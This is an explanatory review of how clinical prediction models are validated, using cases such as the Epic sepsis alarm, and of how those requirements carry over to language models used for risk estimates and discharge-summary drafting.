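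In the ADNEX study, 434 of 894 women had cancer. At a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, the model flagged 414 of them along with 164 women whose tumours were benign, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. This small difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers. Clinicians disagree about the right threshold, so Van Calster and colleagues plot net benefit over a range, here 5% to 40%, which they choose on medical grounds. Picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity would treat a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

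### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why this matters. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

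That test covered more than 38,000 hospital stays, and Patient Safety Solutions reports that the alarm had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alarm with these figures catches 23 of them, misses 47 and goes off for 158 patients without sepsis. Its net benefit is higher than that of either checking everyone or checking nobody only at thresholds between about 6% and 13%. It is therefore useful only to a hospital prepared to check between roughly 8 and 17 patients for each true case.

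Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and clinically unhelpful. The model's performance also varied by place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

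Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this version ranked patients about as well as Epic had reported. But the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, even though each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital in Michigan that used Emory's cut-off would have missed many more cases. Even with local cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

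Each hospital visit counts once in those AUROCs, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within four hours, AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. A claim about how well any model predicts an event that happens at a particular time therefore needs to state the time window and whether performance was measured per patient or per prediction.

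### Why validation is never finished

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no number of studies can establish that a model works everywhere, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. For example, the Wells score for pulmonary embolism depends partly on a doctor's judgment of whether another diagnosis is less likely. Doctors often disagree about this, so the same patient can get different scores.

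A model can also rely on misleading patterns in its measurements that a test at the same hospitals won't reveal. One network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, symptoms, type of scanner and urgency of the scan. The network had apparently relied more on these factors than on the appearance of the bone.

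A model's calibration can worsen over time, as it did for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Early in a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the worsening calibration. Successful use of a model can also make its predictions less accurate, because doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the event.

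Describing a model as "validated" can obscure all this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term ill defined and warns that people may wrongly take it as approval for clinical use. The practical alternative to relying on the term is to check a model locally before using it, monitor it afterwards and recalibrate it when necessary.

Pretraining on huge amounts of data doesn't remove the need for local checks. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested three networks pretrained on artificial tables. Like language models, these networks read examples as a prompt instead of being refitted. In one test, the share of patients who died or became dependent after a stroke was 80% in one population and 55% in the other, and every model's predicted risks were badly wrong on average. Recalibrating on 500 local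 patients cut the typical error from at least 20 percentage points to about 2. Recalibrating on 100 patients helped less, and in simulations it often made calibration worse.

### Applying the same tests to a language model

The requirements for a clinical classifier apply unchanged to a language model. Every measure in Van Calster and colleagues' core set needs only a probability for each patient and an outcome of 1 or 0. A language model can supply the probability as its token probability for "yes", a stated percentage or the share of repeated answers that are "yes". The outcome, such as whether the patient had sepsis, is the same for any model. If a language model gives only a label, researchers can still calculate sensitivity, specificity and net benefit, but they have no probabilities to calibrate.

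One objection is that a language model's probabilities were never meant to be risks. *Position: Express Your Doubts* argues that different uses of language models call for different and sometimes conflicting probabilities. For a patient with a 30% risk of sepsis, a model trained to give the best single answer should put nearly all its probability on "no", so a doctor couldn't use that probability as a risk. A model meant to estimate risk should put 30% on "yes".

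Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, put the objection in their subtitle, "Next-Word Probability Is Not Pre-test Probability". The pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result arrives. A doctor then updates it using the test's sensitivity and specificity:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{p \times \text{sens}}{p \times \text{sens} + (1-p)(1-\text{spec})}$$

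In the journal version of this work, the models' token probabilities gave heart failure a probability near 33%, when only 11% of the patients had it. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a positive result raises a pre-test probability of 11% to 36%, but raises one of 33% to 69%. An error in the model's estimate therefore carries through to every later step of the diagnosis.

The objection is a good reason to distrust token probabilities, but it doesn't exempt them from the usual tests. Gao and colleagues found the problem by comparing the models' numbers with diagnoses, as they would have for a classifier.

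Different ways of getting a probability from the same model also need separate tests. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities a model states (explicit) with its token probabilities (implicit). Across six open models and five medical datasets, the explicit probabilities discriminated less well than the implicit ones. The gap was larger for small models and for datasets where one outcome was much rarer than the other. Gao and colleagues found both methods close to guessing, so neither can be assumed to work on a new task.

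A stated risk may also be on a different scale from the one doctors use. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* tested predictions of death in intensive care after bleeding in the brain. The cut-offs that best separated deaths from survivals were between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language models, but well below 0.5 for XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. At a cut-off of 0.5, the language models predicted death for many patients who survived. This suggests that their stated risks were too high but does not prove it, because a best cut-off does not measure calibration. In one version of the prompt, all the labelled examples were patients who had died, which may have raised the risks the models gave.

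### Comparisons with conventional classifiers

The usual tests also make it possible to compare a language model with the classifier it might replace. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, gave 15 language models the records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and asked them to predict seven outcomes. They trained six conventional methods on the same kind of records. These are the best AUROCs for five of the outcomes in the older of their two datasets:

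| Outcome | Best conventional method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.734 | 0.646 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |

For readmission, 13 of the 15 language models ranked patients slightly worse than guessing. The comparison favours the conventional methods because they were trained on thousands of patients from the hospital where the test took place, and the language models were not. But a hospital with its own records could train conventional methods the same way, so the comparison is relevant to its choice between the two. The language models included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

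REACT-LLM reports AUROC, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the last two, and none of the three assesses calibration.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) tested newer models on children with suspected appendicitis. The authors' own system uses a small language model to extract facts from a written description and XGBoost to calculate the risk. Its AUROC was 0.982 at the German hospital that supplied the training data and 0.804 at a second hospital. The calibration slope fell from 1.11 to 0.51, so the risks at the second hospital were much too extreme. Judged by ECE alone, however, the probabilities would have seemed better there, because ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.096. ECE was higher at the first hospital because the risks there were too high on average.

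They also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models for a direct diagnosis, but only as a yes or no. At the second hospital, 230 of the 301 children had appendicitis. GPT-5.5 identified 152 of them, missed 78 and wrongly flagged 10 other children. From the published counts, sending every child to a surgeon would have a higher net benefit than using GPT-5.5's labels to choose, unless the threshold were above 56%. Using a threshold that high means counting an unnecessary consultation as worse than a missed appendicitis, which few doctors would accept. GPT-5.5's labels are therefore not useful for this decision, despite their specificity of 86%. The hybrid system's labels, which missed only 15 cases, have a higher net benefit than sending everyone for thresholds above about 35%.

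Bateni and Abdolali then swapped the two halves of each description. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62% at the first hospital but rose from 71% to 80% at the second. Another language model had reworded each version and introduced a few errors, so order may not explain the whole change. A conventional classifier receives the same table of values whatever order a doctor writes them in. For a language model, the prompt, the order of the facts and the model version are part of the predictor, so a hospital that changes any of them has to check the results again.

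### Training on what happened next

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) show that training on outcomes can greatly improve a language model's risk estimates. They cut each of 702 hospital records at a random time before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the notes before the cut to write questions, such as whether the patient would need dialysis during the stay. It then used the later notes to decide whether the event had happened. This produced 6,900 questions, about a quarter of which had the answer "yes".

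Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a logarithmic scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. They then tested it on 500 questions about other patients:

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% for every question | 0.200 | Not reported | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |
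| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |

Before training, the model ranked likely events above unlikely ones fairly well, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was no better than if it had given every event the same probability. Training improved both its ranking and its calibration.

GPT-5 did almost as well without this training. The difference is too small to matter, especially as the 500 questions came from only about 50 hospital stays.

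The AUROC may exaggerate how well the models distinguish patients, because it pools questions about different events. If blood transfusions are common and deaths are rare, a model can rank the transfusion questions above the death questions without using any information about the individual patients. Calculating a separate AUROC for each event would avoid this. The study also doesn't report net benefit or compare the models with conventional classifiers, and its notes come from one hospital. By the standards applied to the sepsis alarm, the study is a promising internal validation, but GPT-5 or the trained model would still need external tests for each decision it was meant to support.

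Delphi-2M, a generative model of health records, has already had an external test. Shmatko and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It has the same basic design as a GPT language model, but its tokens are mainly diagnoses instead of fragments of words. For each possible next event *k* it computes a rate λ<sub>k</sub>, and the probability that this event comes next is

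$$P(\text{next event is } k) = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

This is the softmax again, with each rate equal to *e* raised to the event's logit. The objection to next-word probabilities does not apply here, because the next token is an event in the patient's life. The rates also determine how soon the event is likely to happen, so researchers can compare the predictions with later diagnoses.

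Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. It predicted the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models built for single diseases. It can also generate possible future health histories for a person. If 15 of 100 generated histories include a heart attack within ten years, the estimated ten-year risk is 15%, which researchers can check like any other risk estimate.

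### Confidence in the answer and risk to the patient

A patient's risk is the chance that the patient has a disease or will have an event. Answer confidence is the chance that the model's answer is right. If a language model says that a patient has no pulmonary embolism and is 97% confident, its confidence is high, but the risk it implies is only 3%. For a yes-or-no question and a risk *r*, the two are related by

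$$\text{confidence} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the answer is "yes"} \\ 1-r & \text{if the answer is "no"} \end{cases}$$

A patient may need treatment even when a model reports high confidence that she does not have the disease. Suppose a woman's ovarian tumour has a 15% chance of being malignant. A well-calibrated model would answer "benign" with 85% confidence, but the risk is above the usual 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, so she should have it. A doctor who read the 85% as reassurance would make the wrong decision, even though the model's confidence was correct.

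The same problem can affect a whole test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a 2% risk of an event and the other 100 have a 40% risk. "No" is the more likely answer for all of them. A model that always says "no", with 98% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, is perfectly calibrated and right 94% of the time. Its labels miss all 58 events and have a net benefit of 0. With a threshold of 10%, treating the 100 high-risk patients catches 40 events and leads to 60 unnecessary treatments, for a net benefit of 0.033. The model's confidence contained the information needed to help these patients, but its labels left it out. Researchers testing whether a language model can guide treatment should therefore ask for the risk of a named event within a stated time, and score that number against whether the event occurred.

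Even a well-calibrated risk can leave out information a doctor needs. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the same probability can reflect two different situations. A 50% risk of appendicitis may mean that the child's symptoms fit appendicitis and gastroenteritis equally well, in which case another test could distinguish them. It may also mean that the child is unlike the patients for whom the model is reliable, in which case it is safer to leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

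## Which validation requirements change when the output is clinical text?

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. To validate software that drafts these summaries, a hospital has to test text, whereas it tests a sepsis alarm by comparing a probability with a diagnosis. Some of the requirements for the alarm apply unchanged to the summaries, while others need a different kind of evidence or make no sense for a document.

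Epic Systems, which also makes the sepsis alarm, sells such a tool. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a university hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands. The tool used GPT-4o to write the hospital-course section of the discharge letter from a patient's notes. For each of 292 patients, two clinicians scored the tool's draft and the physician's letter for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which was which. Both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The drafts were more concise but less complete. Both clinicians trusted 85.3% of the drafts for routine use, compared with 95.5% of the physicians' letters. Models newer than GPT-4o may write better letters, but testing them raises the same problems.

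### Eleven requirements for one tool

The table applies the requirements for a clinical classifier to this tool. The last column shows whether each verdict draws on published evidence or is the author's own reasoning.

| Requirement | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and population | Carries over unchanged | A draft that a doctor edits carries a different risk from a letter that nobody checks | Own reasoning |
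| Independent test data | Carries over in altered form | The model may have read the test cases, or their outcomes, during training | Evidence |
| Reference standard | Carries over in altered form | Clinicians have to judge what is true and what is missing, and they disagree | Evidence |
| Sample size | Carries over in altered form | Claims about one patient tend to be right or wrong together | Evidence |
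| Discrimination | Has no counterpart | A letter does not rank patients | Own reasoning |
| Calibration | Has no counterpart | A letter without a stated confidence gives no probability to check | Own reasoning |
| Decision threshold and utility | Carries over in altered form | One letter informs many decisions, so errors need weights for harm | Evidence |
| Subgroup performance | Carries over unchanged | A good average can hide patients whose letters are poor | Own reasoning |
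| Testing at other sites | Carries over unchanged | Patients and note-keeping differ between hospitals | Own reasoning |
| A fixed version | Carries over in altered form | The prompt and settings are part of the tool, and the vendor can replace the model | Evidence |
| Monitoring | Carries over in altered form | No later diagnosis reveals whether a sentence was true | Evidence and own reasoning |

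The Groningen scores apply to drafts exactly as the tool wrote them, but in the tool's intended use, doctors must review and edit each draft before the letter reaches the next doctor. The scores also may not hold for the wider patient population, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished physician's letter, and Mehri and colleagues could not check whether those 300 were typical.

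Discrimination and calibration would return if a future version attached a confidence to each claim, because researchers could then test both on the claims.

### Test cases the model may remember

A classifier's test patients are independent if their data were not used to build the model. This is harder to establish for a language model, because its training text may include the test cases or reports of what happened next. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash) to predict whether 675 late-stage cancer trials had been completed or stopped early.

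Fezzi separately gave the models each trial's design without its title or registration number and asked them to identify the trial. They returned the exact eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Nobody can guess that number from the design, so the models had evidently learned about these trials in training. Choosing trials with recent results did not prevent this, since Claude identified 66% of those whose results appeared from 2025 onwards. Each model predicted completion about as well from a trial's title and number alone as from the full design.

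The models' AUROCs fell from 0.72–0.90 to 0.57–0.72 on 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. The loss of memorized outcomes may not explain the whole fall, because the later trials may also have been harder to predict. If memorization explained the differences between models, Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 should have been largest on trials whose final status could have been in Claude's training data but not GPT-5.5's. Its lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on 43 trials whose final status could not have been in either model's training data. But only nine of the 43 had stopped, so that comparison is imprecise.

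Fezzi also found that one of the inputs revealed the outcome. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the number who joined, which tends to be low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment had an AUROC of 0.755 by itself, while planned enrolment was no better than guessing. Hospital records can also contain the answer. If a physician has already summarised the patient's stay, a drafting tool can copy the summary, so Mehri and colleagues removed such notes from the input.

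A model is much more likely to have been trained on a public registry than on last month's private records, so contamination is a greater concern when a vendor tests its tool on a public collection of records. To guard against this, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, published only 30% of the cases in their test of medical advice and kept the rest private. To simulate cheating, they gave one system the published answers and trained another on them. Both were nearly perfect on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed this gap.

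### Who decides whether the letter is right?

The clinicians in Groningen reported no fabricated statements, but they did not have the patients' full records, so they could not have told a plausible false statement from a true one. The reference standard for accuracy has to be the record, and the one for completeness also requires deciding which facts matter.

Agreement between reviewers can look high when errors are rare. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with the agreement expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

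$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose clinicians find errors in 40 of 1,000 statements. A judge model also flags 40 statements, including 27 that the clinicians flagged. The judge and the clinicians agree on 97.4% of the statements, but two reviewers who each flagged 4% at random would agree on 92.3%. Kappa is therefore about 0.66. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.97.

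*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly these two values, 0.655 and 0.972, for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it checked 15,891 events that another model had extracted from 52 discharge summaries. In the example, the judge misses a third of the errors, which is easy to overlook when agreement is 0.97. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports the same pattern of high raw agreement and lower chance-corrected agreement when most answers were wrong.

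In Groningen, the two clinicians who reviewed the drafts agreed that most were good but often disagreed about which were bad. Agreement on total scores was 0.87 by a statistic related to AC1. But at least one clinician distrusted 43 of the drafts, and both distrusted only nine of these. If the two distrusted drafts at the same rate, kappa for trust is about 0.28.

Omissions are harder to assess than false statements. Agreement on the Groningen drafts was 0.93 for correctness and 0.74 for completeness. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which covers answers to questions about eyes, a judge model and a senior eye specialist had a kappa of 0.788 for accuracy and 0.436 for completeness. The specialist and a junior doctor also agreed less on completeness (0.572) than on accuracy (0.664). These figures support the recommendation in *AI Consilium* (2026) to validate a judge model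 against physicians separately for each criterion.

Even the newest judge models cannot simply replace clinicians. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians who had scored written answers on five clinical tasks:

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best judge model's agreement with physicians |
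|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic cases (NEJM CPCs) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Clinical reasoning cases (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column makes the judges look better than they would be in practice, because a hospital would not know in advance which one was best for its task. On the landmark cases, Claude agreed with physicians only 28% of the time and GPT-5 only 30%. The same answers to those cases scored an average of 57% when Claude judged them and 74% when Gemini did.

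Buckley and colleagues improved a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, by training it on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and on three of the five tasks it matched or exceeded physicians' agreement with each other. A hospital could run this model on its own computers but would need scores from its own clinicians to train and test it.

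LLM judges do better when the criteria are explicit. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that its judge agreed with physicians (kappa 0.852) when sorting answers to questions about surgery into four categories. Judges' bias towards AI-written text may have lessened. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all favoured AI-written replies over clinicians' own, but Buckley and colleagues found that newer models did not systematically prefer their own output when judging.

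The scoring rules can also be too generous. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 the first 50 tokens or fewer of published diagnostic cases. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 12%. Official answers may be wrong as well. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes 50 medical calculations that physicians worked out themselves. Their answers matched the benchmark's original answers on 10 and recomputed answers on 37. The physicians were settling disagreements, so the error rate in the whole benchmark may be lower.

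### Thousands of claims from a few patients

A test of 100 letters with 20 claims each produces 2,000 marks, but it is not as informative as 2,000 separate patients, because claims in one letter are rarely independent. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if claims in a letter are no more alike than claims in different letters and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With *N* claims in total and *m* per letter, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative is

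$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a ρ of 0.1, the 2,000 claims are worth about 690 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5, they are worth about 190.

Wu and colleagues' test of medical advice has 100 cases and ten altered versions of each, and they measured correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case. By the same formula, the test's 1,100 tasks are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole cases. A hospital couldn't reuse these correlations for claims within a letter and would have to measure how strongly the claims in its own letters are correlated.

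Rare errors also call for large samples. If reviewers find no errors of a certain kind in *n* independent letters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even with full records, reviewers who found no fabrication in 292 letters could not have ruled out a rate of about 1%. To show that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, they would need to check about 3,000 letters and find no such error.

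### Utility, subgroups and other hospitals

Net benefit applies to one decision threshold, but a letter can affect a prescription, a follow-up scan and a referral, each with its own threshold. The closest equivalent is to weight errors by the harm they could cause. Wu and colleagues count a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24. They chose these weights because small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. That is a reasonable way to choose weights for comparing models, but a hospital also has to decide how much harm to accept in return for the time drafts save.

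Each subgroup needs enough letters for its results to be informative. Median scores for the Groningen drafts were similar across departments, at 13.75 to 14.5 out of 15, but some neurology drafts scored only 9. Only three letters came from dentistry, too few to support any conclusion about that department.

Testing at other sites matters as much for letters as for the sepsis alarm. The Groningen tool could use laboratory results and scans only if a clinician had mentioned them in the notes, so it would have less information at a hospital where doctors leave those results in a separate part of the record. Tests at other sites are uncommon, though. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, of which two tested the model on data from elsewhere and one analysed risks to patients.

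### Prompts, settings and silent updates

A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input. The output of a drafting tool also depends on its prompt, its sampling settings and the model that the vendor runs. In Groningen, Epic chose the model and kept the exact prompt secret, so the hospital could not have independently repeated the test with the same components.

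Rewording the prompt can affect errors more than developers of classifiers would expect. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from 25 primary care consultations in each of 18 experiments. They counted an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. With one prompt, the 25 notes contained four major fabrications and 24 major omissions. A revised prompt with more detailed style rules reduced these to one fabrication and ten omissions. However, asking the model to extract a list of facts before it wrote the note led to 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions.

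The model and its sampling settings were the same throughout. The lowest error rates are probably optimistic, because Asgari and colleagues improved the prompts by testing them on consultations of the same kind and then reported the best results. A new set of consultations would give a fairer estimate.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Mehri and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero and generated each letter once. They describe the output as deterministic but did not test this. Fezzi also set Gemini's temperature to zero, yet repeated forecasts for the same trial typically varied by about two percentage points. DeepSeek was less stable. On 150 trials, 43% of its forecasts never changed over six runs, but 21% switched between 0 and 100. Its AUROC ranged from 0.723 to 0.798 across runs. The equivalent test for a drafting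 tool would be to generate several letters from the same record and check whether important facts appear in all of them.

Providers can also replace a model without changing the name that customers use to request it. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in two rounds of tests a few days apart. By the second round, Google was answering those requests with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the AUROC for ranking trials had risen from 0.815 to 0.868. Fezzi had also improved the prompts and the software that read the replies, but the other three models' AUROCs rose by no more than 0.018, so the new model probably accounts for most of the change. A different update could shorten letters and drop information that doctors need, so a hospital has reason to keep a fixed set of test records and run the model on them again after any change.

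Rerunning the model on old records will not reveal changes in the patients or in how doctors write notes. Hospitals can compare the sepsis alarm's predictions with later diagnoses, but nobody routinely records whether each sentence in a letter was true. Doctors' edits are an incomplete substitute because they miss errors that nobody noticed. Clinicians therefore need to review a sample of letters regularly.

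Judge models can help choose that sample. Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro check 52 summaries built from corrected timelines. Human reviewers upheld 39 of the 262 errors it flagged. The model still ranked the summaries fairly well by number of errors, with a correlation of 0.77. A hospital could use it to find letters to review more closely, but reporting its count as the error rate would overstate the errors almost sevenfold.

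### Fabrications and omissions

A classifier cannot invent an operation or leave out an allergy, so its validation has no measure for either. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors compare each note with the transcript of the consultation, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. These are the totals for all 450 notes:

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
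| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of fabrications) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because the fabrication rate is a share of what the model wrote, while the omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, including remarks that no doctor would put in a note. Counting errors per note avoids this problem. Fabrications were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

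These figures come from one superseded model and a small set of consultations, and the researchers were developing their own product. In other studies, fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6% (*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*). Much of this spread may come from how researchers count errors, since Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found no agreed definition of hallucination. A study might count only invented facts, or also include faulty reasoning and false citations. So a hospital cannot compare two tools by their published rates unless the researchers marked the same kind of error in the same way.

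Ratings of overall quality cannot replace counting errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries for 100 patients in San Francisco. They rated the quality of the model's summaries an average of 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' summaries 3.77, a difference too small to be conclusive. But the model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries.

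Where an error appears can affect whether anyone notices it. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, major fabrications were most common in the plan, which sets out what others should do next. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* suggests that different types of error tend to occur in different parts of a summary. Reviewers could therefore spend more time on the sections where dangerous errors are most likely.

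### How much harm could an error do?

In the San Francisco study, individual errors by the model and by physicians had almost the same potential for harm, about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. But the model made more errors, and its letters had a higher average harm score than the physicians' letters (0.84 compared with 0.36). One of the model's letters could have caused permanent harm, and none of the physicians' could have. The low average scores give some reassurance about reviewed drafts, but the study is too small to rule out rare but severe harm.

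Wu and colleagues built their test, NOHARM, to measure harm directly. They started with 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. For each case they listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Recommending a harmful action or failing to recommend a necessary one counts as an error. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

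In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

In the latest version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four systems that look up medical sources. These made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

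The test's strict marking may partly explain the large share of omissions. A judge model compared each reply with the list of actions and often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it. Still, the judge agreed with physicians (kappa 0.804) slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.784). The rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan for these selected cases, so they don't estimate how often patients are harmed.

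For a discharge summary, reviewers could apply the same method to facts instead of actions. They would list the facts the next doctor needs, rate the harm of leaving out each one, and separately rate any false statements. A missing penicillin allergy could then count for more than several missing normal test results.

### Retrieved documents and longer conversations

Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. In Wu and colleagues' test, the four systems that did this had the lowest rates of severe error. They also lost less accuracy than general models when irrelevant details of a case changed, although every model lost some. But instructions to give complete advice made the retrieval systems' answers worse, while improving those of the general models.

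Retrieval can also introduce errors. *Large language models in healthcare* points out that the retrieved documents may be incomplete, outdated or irrelevant. For a discharge tool, the important documents are the patient's own notes. If the search misses the note that records an allergy, the model cannot include the allergy in the letter. A test should therefore record which notes the model received. Researchers can also remove a note or add an outdated medication list and see how the letter changes.

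A doctor may then ask the tool to shorten its draft or answer a question about it. Each request produces new text that the original test did not cover, and a shorter version may omit an allergy. Validation therefore has to cover the whole conversation, a requirement that doesn't arise for an alarm that produces one score at a time. Judge models may also help evaluate these conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, GPT-4o rated the safety of whole conversations about suicide risk, and its chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

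How people use the tool also affects the result, and testing the model by itself doesn't measure this. Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each, with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but those who used it exchanged only 1.8 messages per case on average and often left out good advice it had given.

### Could the model's own confidence replace a requirement?

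Suppose a drafting tool marked every sentence it was unsure of, so that doctors could check only those. Before relying on the marks, the hospital would have to know how often the unmarked sentences are wrong, which it can learn only by having clinicians compare letters with records. Because errors in those sentences should be rare, the comparison needs more text. To show that fewer than one in 100 is wrong, reviewers would have to find no errors in about 300 independent sentences. For a limit of one in 500, they would need about 1,500.

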